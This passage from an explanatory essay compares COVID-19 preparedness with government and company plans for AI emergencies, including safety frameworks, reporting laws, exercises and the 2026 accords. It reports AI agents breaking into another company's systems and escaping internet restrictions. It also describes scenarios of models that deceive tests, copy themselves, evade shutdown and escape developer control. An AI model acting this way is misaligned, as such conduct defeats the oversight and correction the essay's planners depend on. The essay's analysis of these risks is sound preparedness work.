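Manufacturing is a more troubling example because the preparations were not meant for influenza alone. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in an emergency. Warp Speed used it for two COVID-19 vaccines. In early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of one with material from the other, and the company had to discard up to 15 million doses. Regulators halted production in April. By then no American had received vaccine made there, but Canada had imported about 1.5 million AstraZeneca doses from the factory and was giving them to the public. The factory had nominally been ready for years, but its staff had little experience making vaccine on that scale.

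### What the useful preparations had in common

| Preparation | Intended for | In regular use before 2020? | Result in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised spike | MERS and related viruses | Yes, in research | Part of both mRNA vaccines |
| Oxford's carrier virus | Many viruses | Yes, in trials | A vaccine within a year |
| ISARIC protocol | Any severe new infection | In some outbreaks | 20,133 patients in three months |
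| NIHR hospital network | Any disease | Yes | RECOVERY |
| REMAP-CAP | Severe pneumonia | Yes | Evidence for tocilizumab |
| Antiviral stocks | Influenza | No | None |
| Baltimore factory | Pandemic vaccines | Little | Contaminated doses |

The useful preparations each applied to a range of threats. Graham's team had chosen to study coronaviruses because SARS and MERS had shown that the family was dangerous, though they did not predict SARS-CoV-2. The ISARIC researchers wrote their protocol without naming a disease.

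Most of the preparations that proved useful were also in use between emergencies. Research nurses in British hospitals were already running cancer and heart trials in 2019, so they didn't have to be trained from scratch. By contrast, stockpiled masks and drugs age in storage, as the American reserve of respirators did, and a factory that rarely makes anything loses skilled staff.

Researchers with long-term funding could also redirect their work quickly, without applying for new money or permission. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, by leaders of the UK's Medical Research Council, describes how they switched to the new virus almost at once. A Glasgow laboratory sequenced the virus from Scotland's first patient within 48 hours.

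Some preparations that existed only on paper proved useful. The ISARIC protocol went unused in Britain for years and still worked, probably because documents don't deteriorate as factories do and its writers had stayed in touch. British officials also turned the draft influenza bill they had written after Exercise Cygnus into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The draft was useful because many of its measures, such as letting retired doctors return to work, did not depend on which virus was spreading.

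### Do we remember only the successes?

One objection to this pattern is that it comes from looking at preparations that worked. In 2020 developers tried almost every known way of making a vaccine, as *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* points out, so some were likely to succeed. Afterwards it is easy to trace a successful vaccine back to earlier work that looks farsighted.

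A better test starts from a list drawn up before the results were known. On 23 January 2020 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund founded in 2017 to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases, chose its first three COVID-19 projects. All three had the features described above. Moderna's succeeded. The fund had been supporting the University of Queensland's work on a method for responding quickly to new viruses since 2019, but the university abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because recipients falsely tested positive for HIV. Inovio, an American company, had already tested a DNA vaccine against MERS in people, but its COVID-19 vaccine never won approval from American or European regulators.

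Other vaccines also failed despite equally strong prior research. Merck adapted the technology of its licensed Ebola vaccine but gave up in January 2021 after weak results. CureVac, a German company, had worked on mRNA for two decades and used the stabilised spike, but its vaccine was only 48% effective. This may be because CureVac, unlike its rivals, had not used the altered RNA building block.

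The features were not strictly necessary either. Two Chinese companies, Sinovac and Sinopharm, made their vaccines by growing the virus and killing it, a method many decades old. These vaccines made up almost half of all doses delivered worldwide by October 2021, although they protected less well than the mRNA vaccines.

So a preparation with these features had a better chance of being relevant, but it could easily fail. That is an argument for having several. If each vaccine has a 20% chance of success and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

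$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^7 \approx 0.79$$

The vaccines' chances of success were not independent, since nearly all the leading ones relied on the spike protein. If antibodies against the spike had not protected people, most of the seven would have failed together. Developers have searched for an HIV vaccine for four decades without success, and against a virus like that, the same preparations would have looked like a waste. Adam Ritchie, who worked on the Oxford vaccine, told a UK Parliament committee that some of the team's readiness was luck and some was "making your own luck by design".

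Judging preparations by the pandemic that happened also affects which ones look like failures. If bird flu had begun to spread between people in 2020, doctors would have handed out the antivirals, manufacturers would have adapted their yearly influenza vaccine, and few people outside the field would have heard of the stabilised spike protein. The fair criticism of the antiviral stock is that officials could have known in 2006 that it would help in only one kind of pandemic, and perhaps not much in that one. The case for the hospital research network is stronger because the network would have been useful in almost any pandemic and was worth its cost in ordinary years.

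### Keeping what worked

Hallett's main worry about vaccines and drugs is that Britain will let the capability it had in 2019 "wither". She recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. Her other four recommendations concern safety data, payments to people injured by vaccines, and efforts to raise and monitor uptake. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), published on 16 October, addresses all five. The government had already broken up the Vaccine Taskforce in 2022 and moved its work to other bodies.

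In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy. *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes larger stocks of testing chemicals, a new service for mass testing and tracing, and a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which now makes vaccines in Oxfordshire. A factory that makes vaccines every year should stay in better working order than an idle one. But the partnership also ties Britain closely to one company and one technology, and the Government Actuary's Department's *GAD modelling supports pandemic preparedness work* (2026) warns against relying on too few vaccine candidates.

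In August 2025, by contrast, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, including work on influenza, and said it would favour other technologies.

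## What plans exist for an AI emergency, and have any been tested?

An AI crisis is an emergency caused by AI systems or their misuse, in which governments must make decisions within days or weeks. At the end of 2026, no government had published an AI crisis plan as detailed as the American outbreak checklist of 2016 or Britain's influenza strategy. China's State Council briefly mentioned the security risks of AI when it revised its general emergency plan in early 2025. There are also proposals from researchers, AI companies' own safety rules, some reporting laws, and two agreements from September 2026.

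Few of these documents name triggers, decision-makers and actions together, as the American checklist did.

### Proposals from researchers

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early proposal, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with three imagined emergencies. They took some ideas from pandemic planning, including the model for a new federal office.

In the first scenario, a company uses its AI to speed up its own research. One generation of the system makes research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. This starts an intelligence explosion, in which many years of progress happen in a few years. The safety staff ask to slow down, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might overtake them. Within days or months, the researchers can no longer understand or control the system. In the second scenario,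 a foreign state steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In the third, a company publishes its model's weights, and users find a cheap way around the safeguards that stop it from helping to make biological weapons.

The proposed response is most specific for the first scenario. Within 48 hours, the government would halt work on the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and security experts together. Wasil and colleagues call the later steps speculation, though they think the government would probably take over development and try to reach an agreement with China. Officials would first need legal authority to stop a company's research, but the paper does not name a law that provides it. For the other two scenarios, it concentrates on prevention, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

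They also considered how a warning could get lost. A company's employees might notice a danger that no official hears about. A junior official might hear about it but not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who does not see why faster AI research threatens national security. To prevent this, they recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, and inspectors based inside companies, as in American nuclear power plants. They also wanted emergency plans with triggers, flowcharts and contact details, and regular drills to test them. The paper is more an argument for writing a plan, with an outline of its contents, than a plan itself. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report safety tests, which removed one of the few sources of warning available when they wrote.

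The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has called for an emergency playbook that treats accidents, security breaches and deliberate misuse separately, since each needs a different response. Some aid workers point to the system that relief agencies adopted after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, in which a different agency leads on each area, such as shelter or health. Relief agencies usually know what kind of disaster they are dealing with, but an AI emergency might look like an ordinary computer failure at first, and officials might have to choose a lead agency before they knew what had happened.

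*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, is mainly about what follows a crisis. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible until a disaster makes inaction untenable, and that governments should prepare now so that they then adopt good rules. They recommend draft treaties that governments can adapt quickly and agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also want emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to judicial limits, and a formal role in crises for national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The report leaves governments to define the conditions that would trigger the emergency powers.

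Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. The financial crisis supports their argument best, because central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of England's NHS trusts. Wilkinson and colleagues credit Britain's new cyber security centre and its informal contacts with companies for the response. But an independent researcher stopped the attack from spreading by buying a domain name, and Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had never tested its plan for a cyberattack locally.

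The example given for draft treaties is also weaker than it looks. American officials had drafted an agreement to phase out certain refrigerant gases years before other countries accepted one in 2016. This shows that a draft can be kept until it has political support, but not that it can speed up a decision governments have to make within days, when they may disagree about what has happened and who is to blame. The report describes that kind of disagreement as one reason international cooperation on COVID-19 failed.

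### What the companies have promised

AI companies' own frameworks come closer to a conventional plan. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking well-defended systems, and tests its models for them. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

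AI companies' frameworks specify triggers, decision-makers and actions. The company that wrote each framework also runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can change the rules.

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Semafor reported that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on published plans for safety work and on reports about risk.

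There is a serious argument for the change. If one company stops while less careful ones carry on, the pause may achieve little and may reduce the careful company's influence. Wasil and colleagues gave almost the same argument to the leaders of their imaginary company. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge, so the pledge was useful only if the company would keep it under competition. British ministers abandoned their influenza strategy in the middle of an emergency. Anthropic at least withdrew its pledge beforehand and in public, so governments know not to count on it.

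The second test was an actual incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The existing rules tied required actions mainly to what a model could do, so they gave managers little guidance on how to respond to a break-in by the company's own agents. Managers had to decide for themselves what to stop and for how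 long.

The thresholds that OpenAI had written into its framework beforehand did have some effect that summer. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that the model was at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities. Outsiders had no say in whether the safeguards were good enough for a release.

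On 20 September an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training only when confident it had more safeguards. The company had shown that it could stop quickly, but its changes after July had not prevented a second escape.

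### Duties to report

Several governments now require companies to tell them about serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Developers must also publish a framework explaining how they would respond to such incidents, but they decide what the response would be.

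The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model broke into another company's systems but hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in this way. Officials could therefore easily miss the small early incidents that would be most useful as a warning.

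New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice, which most leading developers signed and Meta refused, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale or make a developer withdraw it. This is the clearest legal power to intervene in any of these documents, although the Act does not set out how the Commission would use it in an emergency lasting a few days.

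In early 2020, South Korea authorised a COVID-19 test kit 15 days after confirming its first patient.

### The White House accord and the Chinese channel

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and a board committee will oversee them.

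The outside auditor resembles one of the 2024 proposals, in which Wasil and colleagues called for inspectors inside the companies. Those inspectors would have worked for the government, though, while under the accord each company can work with its own auditor. The signatories agreed to fix the problems these checks reveal, but Business Standard points out that they did not adopt a common testing method. Without one, they have no shared threshold for when a company should stop training or withdraw a model.

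The federal government has done little to fill that gap. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

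The United States and China announced their agreement a few days before the accord. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise regular talks and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share testing methods and be able to warn each other directly of serious incidents.

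As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the US nor China had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The International Health Regulations are much more exact. They give governments four questions for deciding whether an outbreak is serious enough to report, and 24 hours to report it to WHO. Even so, WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a local health commission's public website, not from a formal notification by the Chinese government. A government that wants to stay silent could do so even more easily if the channel has no agreed threshold.

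Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen later in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision. This principle did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

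| Document | Triggers | Who decides | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Levels of dangerous ability | The company's leaders | Add safeguards, or halt development until they are specified |
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Levels of dangerous ability | The company's leaders | Publish risk reports and safety plans, with no firm promise to pause |
| California's law | Defined incidents | The developer decides whether to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
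| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | The developer reports, and the Commission can intervene | Report within 2 to 15 days; possible restriction or withdrawal |
| White House accord | None in common | Each company and its board | Monitor, audit and fix problems |
| US–China channel | "Serious" incidents, not defined in public | Not public | Warn the other government |

### Exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, ran two exercises with companies in 2024 on AI security incidents. It used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and officials can share information about attacks that involve AI systems. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook is about cybersecurity, not a developer losing control of a model.

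The government exercises that officials or journalists described in 2026 dealt mostly with AI as an enemy's weapon. On 27 April, the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, mainly to find AI tools it could adopt quickly. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in Asia and the Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack army networks faster than human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider or improve. The army's account does not list them, so outsiders cannot check whether the army acts on them.

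SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a similar exercise for members and staff of two committees of the House of Representatives. In the scenario, China held a military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, and AI-assisted attacks then hit American ports, railways and airports. The participants had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that run them, and to judge how far a response might escalate the conflict.

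Much larger exercises may barely touch on AI. In the alliance's Cyber Coalition exercise in late 2026, about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries spent seven days defending digital copies of their own countries' systems. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) described AI as "oddly peripheral" to the exercise.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has rehearsed a loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Players responded to imagined crises in business, energy and cybersecurity, and RAND collected their views on what governments would need to have ready.

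In another seven games, former federal officials and others played American policymakers. In the scenario, China used public anger about AI and lost jobs to stir up unrest, then moved on to physical attacks on AI facilities. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players could not work out who was responsible quickly enough to respond in time. They found that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without clear communication with Washington. The Crimson Contagion exercise had exposed similar confusion.

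Each game lasted two hours, which is long enough to show where players get stuck but not whether a response would work. RAND started and paid for the games itself, partly with donations, so no government has to act on the results. British officials left much undone even after exercises Alice and Cygnus, which their own government had run.

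## Are detailed plans worth writing years before an AI crisis?

Governments have written far less about AI emergencies than they had about influenza by 2019, but it is not obvious that they should write as much. Britain's influenza strategy was more detailed than any government's AI crisis plan, yet ministers could use almost none of it in March 2020.

The argument against writing detailed AI plans years ahead rests on four claims:

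1. Planners have to pick a scenario, and the real crisis will be a different one.
2. AI changes so fast that the plan will be out of date when officials need it.
3. A finished plan reassures people who ought to be worried.
4. Leaders who did not write the plan will drop it under pressure.

If these four claims are right, governments should put their effort into staff, equipment and legal powers instead of detailed plans. The experience of COVID-19 supports each claim to some extent. But the claims are much stronger against detail about the threat, such as what an AI system can do, than against detail about the response, such as who decides and under what law.

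### Planning for the wrong emergency

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, studied plans for disasters that the planners had never handled. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because they promised more than anyone could deliver. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press), which he wrote during the 2010 BP oil spill, describes the plans for Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. The oil industry had claimed that it could deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels. Of every 4,000 barrels, its planners expected to skim up 1,000, disperse 1,000, and lose 400 to evaporation and weathering. They expected to recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore.

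On these figures, the industry would have collected 2,500 of 4,000 barrels, or 62.5%. Clarke counts recovering 20% as a success and says nobody has achieved even that on open water. The planners had taken their assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them almost unchanged to a huge spill.

Clarke found the same habit in other industries. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, explains that electricity companies deal with storms often and nuclear accidents rarely, so they adapted their storm plans for nuclear accidents. Likening a rare disaster to a familiar one lets managers treat an unpredictable event as an ordinary, acceptable risk. British officials did much the same when they assumed that preparing for influenza had prepared the country for anything.

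The familiar AI disaster is a cyberattack. Most of the government exercises described in 2026 treated AI as a faster weapon for a human enemy, which suits the agencies that already defend networks. Those agencies know how to shut out an intruder, but they have much less experience with a company whose own model is causing damage from inside, and none with a model that is trying to avoid being switched off.

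AI emergencies may also vary more than pandemics do. Akash Wasil, lead author of the 2024 proposal on AI emergencies, makes this point in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. Every pandemic involves a biological agent, but an AI emergency could come from terrorists misusing a model, a system that escapes its developer's control, or a foreign rival that deploys AI without safeguards.

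Planners can avoid relying on one scenario by writing in general terms, but they then risk being as vague as the American checklist of 2016 was about testing. The ISARIC protocol for hospital research was both general and precise. It could specify exact forms, samples and consent procedures because researchers need the same ones for any severe infection.

### How fast a plan goes out of date

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months.

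If the length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of $2^{t/d}$. For a plan that is two years old and a doubling time of four months, the factor is

$$2^{24/4} = 2^6 = 64$$

If the length of task the best model can manage doubles every four months, and that length was one hour when officials approved the plan, it would be 64 hours two years later, more than a week and a half of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 52 hours with a doubling time of 4.2 months, and 11 hours with one of seven months, roughly METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

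| Age of plan | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |

Hallett wants Britain to reassess its emergency strategy at least every three years. That is reasonable for floods and influenza, but AI could change so much in three years, even at the slower rate, that the strategy would describe systems very different from the current ones.

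A 64-fold increase in task length does not make AI 64 times as dangerous, though. A model could do serious harm with a short task, such as supplying the one step that a would-be bomb-maker cannot work out, while a 64-hour programming job may be harmless. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, where success is easy to check. Defenders can use better models too, and the damage a model does depends on who can use it, whether it follows its instructions, how good its safeguards are, and how well possible victims have protected themselves.

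The figure is more useful for showing which parts of a plan will become outdated. Suppose planners assume that an AI agent left alone will get stuck within an hour, so they give officials a full day to meet before acting. Two years later, an agent could complete many dangerous steps before the meeting started. The list of people who should attend might still be correct, apart from a few staff changes that are easy to update.

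COVID-19 is little help in judging how plans go out of date in this way, because the biology of influenza hardly changed between 2011 and 2020. The worst faults in Britain's 2011 influenza strategy were already there when the government published it.

### Plans that reassure

Clarke argues that many plans are written for an audience outside the organisation. In the early 1980s, members of Congress examined the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war. Guillén recounts that managers had worked out who would replace colleagues who died and what transport would remain. The politicians asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Clarke thinks such plans come out of disputes among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, rather than simply being invented by powerful people to deceive the public. A document that appears to settle the matter suits many of the parties.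 Clarke says that in Alaska, government officials approved the oil industry's plans without demanding realistic tests of the equipment.

Guillén notices that Clarke is undecided about how much harm fantasy documents do. In parts of the book, they seem to have no effect on how an organisation works. Towards the end, Clarke argues that they make managers less vigilant and that prevention suffers when staff believe someone has a plan for failure. Guillén suspects the second view is right but thinks Clarke needed better evidence for it.

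The false confidence of British ministers is some of that evidence, but much of that confidence seems to have come from international praise rather than the length of the strategy. An exercise can expose an unrealistic promise, as Crimson Contagion did with HHS's optimism about respirators.

Waiting for a disaster and learning from it is no safer. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that the "lessons learned" reports that follow disasters are often fantasy documents themselves, because officials write them to prove that somebody in authority has done something. The 12 actions agreed after Exercise Alice fit this description, since nobody was responsible for them.

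AI companies face a similar temptation when they write safety frameworks, because regulators, investors and the public read them. Their promises may still be true, but outsiders cannot tell a realistic safeguard from a hopeful one until an independent tester tries to break it.

### Plans that leaders drop

British and American leaders set aside documents that earlier governments had left them. New Zealand's ministers also went far beyond their influenza plan, and the country did better as a result, so abandoning a plan is sometimes the right decision.

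Eriksson and McConnell argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* (2011) that planning is less closely linked to results than people assume. A response can fail despite good planning or succeed despite poor planning, because many things influence it and planners can anticipate only some of them. They still see value in planning, but they warn against expecting too much of planners or rushing to blame them. Their view fits the seven places compared earlier better than a simple verdict for or against plans does.

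Some professionals have the opposite problem and stick to a plan for too long. *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach* (Svensson, 2024) reports on research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic into how crisis managers judge their own performance. All 11 indicators they identified stressed control, rational organisation, or following routines and plans. Deverell thinks managers would act more freely if they expected crises to be confusing and full of surprises. In an AI crisis, politicians could therefore ignore a plan while the officials below them stuck to it too long.

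Laws are harder to drop than plans. South Korea's rule on the emergency approval of test kits dates from the presidency of Park Geun-hye, and officials used it under her successor and political opponent, Moon Jae-in. By contrast, the American rule that made AI developers report their safety tests rested on an earlier president's order, so President Trump was able to cancel it with a signature.

Creating an institution by law does not guarantee that it will work. After COVID-19, Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness to advise the president, clarify each agency's responsibilities, and run drills. Wasil recommended the same features for AI. By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration had left the office with almost no staff.

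### What the argument against plans leaves out

The four claims are mostly about bad plans. The poor results of highly ranked countries do not show that good plans are useless, because the rankings did not measure the quality of plans. A strategy that ruled out stopping a virus could get the same score as a well-rehearsed procedure for identifying one.

South Korea and Taiwan had plans that fitted the threat and worked well, but both had recently suffered from a similar virus. Nobody has yet lived through an AI crisis of the kind that planners fear, and Clarke's theory predicts that plans made without such experience are the most likely to be fantasy. He also describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm, so he does not reject planning in general.

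Small incidents could give AI planners some of that experience. The MERS outbreak was serious enough to make South Korea change its law, and similar enough to COVID-19 that the change helped. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might do the same for AI, because it showed officials what a loss of control can look like. But it injured nobody, so it put much less pressure on governments to act.

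Even without experience, governments can settle some questions that arise in any emergency, such as who makes the decisions, whom a company should call at night, and which law allows an official to order a model switched off. Confusion over such questions slowed the US response in the Crimson Contagion exercise and again in 2020. Wasil noticed a similar gap in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order directed federal agencies to test whether models had become dangerous but did not settle what the government should do if they had.

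These needs vary by scenario. The theft of a model would mainly concern the intelligence agencies, while a biological attack planned with AI would involve health officials from the first day. Governments cannot name one lead agency in advance for every AI emergency, but they can decide who will choose the agency and how quickly.

Many disaster researchers argue that the work of planning is worth more than the document, because officials meet, find gaps and learn whom to trust. The ISARIC researchers benefited this way. But the benefit fades as people change jobs, so officials have to repeat the work to keep it. That is an argument for short plans and frequent practice.

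Detailed preparation has also succeeded at least once against a technological threat that had never occurred. *Preparing for the Future* (2000), an article otherwise pessimistic about how ready managers are for new kinds of crisis, calls the preparations for the Millennium bug an unexpected success. Engineers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. They knew the fault and the date and could test each system beforehand, whereas nobody will know the date of an AI crisis or be able to test for every fault that might cause one. People still disagree about how much of the calm in January 2000 was due to the repairs and how much to the threat having been exaggerated.

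### Using COVID-19 as a guide to AI

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew on the pandemic to argue that gradual AI progress would not be much safer than sudden progress unless institutions improved. In one definition of gradual progress, the world economy doubles in size over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. Many people find this prospect reassuring because governments would have time to learn from early problems, act on warnings and agree that the danger was real. Krakovna pointed out that governments had all these advantages with COVID-19 and that most did not use them. Few countries applied the lessons of SARS to a slightly different virus. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China but mostly failed to build up testing or buy equipment, and as late as March 2020 people were dismissing the virus as no worse than influenza.

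Another researcher replied that AI differs from pandemics in ways that should help early planning. The underlying reasons an AI system pursues the wrong goals will probably stay much the same as systems improve, so people can study them in weaker systems first. Decision-makers might have years, rather than the two months most governments took in 2020. Developers can also decline to release a dangerous system, while nobody could prevent a new virus from arising. The researcher also thought COVID-19 had presented many new problems, but critics answered that the worst failures involved familiar ones, such as slow approval of tests. The researcher accepted that this weakened the point.

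Krakovna is right that a warning is not enough. But COVID-19 does not show that institutions in general cannot learn, because South Korea had learned a great deal in under five years. Her argument is strongest for governments that a threat has never badly hurt, and AI has not yet badly hurt any government. Hopes of having years to decide also look weaker after 2026, when about two months separated the first serious escape by OpenAI's agents from the next.

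Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House draw a different lesson from COVID-19, their report's main example of what to avoid. The pandemic was large enough that it could have forced countries to cooperate, but it produced few lasting international rules. They think the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked better because all the major economies suffered, the cause was fairly clear, institutions already existed to handle it, and a few of them had the authority to act quickly. With COVID-19, governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and countries blamed one another.

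By these conditions, an AI crisis would probably resemble COVID-19 more than the 2008 financial crisis. Investigators might need weeks to establish whether a model, a foreign government or an ordinary fault had caused the damage. China and the United States would have strong reasons to blame each other, and no international body has the standing on AI that central banks had on finance. There is therefore less reason to hope that a disaster would produce good rules, but more reason to prepare them in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues drew the conditions from only three crises, chosen for their variety, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a prediction.

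### Where the comparison breaks down

Pandemics and AI crises are closely comparable in some ways. Early information about either is likely to be poor, waiting can be very harmful, and the damage can cross borders faster than diplomats can meet. Officials have to act before they are sure, and they risk looking foolish if the danger passes.

Pandemics recur, so influenza planners could compare their assumptions about deaths, hospital stays and speed of spread with real figures. AI planners have no such figures. If one of them writes that a rogue system could shut down a tenth of the power grid, nobody can say whether that number is ten times too high or too low.

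Private companies also hold most of the information needed in an AI crisis and many of the means to act. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see, and only the developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. In a pandemic, by contrast, public hospitals and laboratories collect much of the evidence, and governments have long had powers to quarantine people. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that rules confine dangerous biological research to approved facilities, while technology companies used to moving fast build the most powerful AI.

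The greatest difference is that an AI system might work against the response. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a system that behaves well in tests so that it can gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it could have copied itself widely and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. Whether future AI would do this is disputed, but planners have to consider it.

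Hallett wants governments to publish their plans and the results of exercises, so that outsiders can see what remains undone. Publishing an influenza plan does not help the virus, but publishing the exact steps for cutting off a rogue AI system might help the system, or a foreign government, get around them. As a compromise, governments could publish who has which powers and whether someone is responsible for acting on each lesson, but keep the technical steps secret and let independent inspectors check them. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, which would bring back some of the danger of false assurance.

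Planners should also assume that some of their own tools will fail. In *A plan for (certain) failure*, Brown and Eriksson (2008) suggest writing emergency plans that still offer guidance when part or even all of the organisation has broken down. Officials in an AI crisis might be unable to trust their email, their video calls, or the AI software they normally use to analyse information. A printed list of telephone numbers and an agreed meeting place would help, and would cost almost nothing.

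### What can wait for AI's help

If AI is going to become much more capable, governments might leave some of the planning to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this idea for an intelligence explosion, which they think could fit a century of progress into a decade or less.

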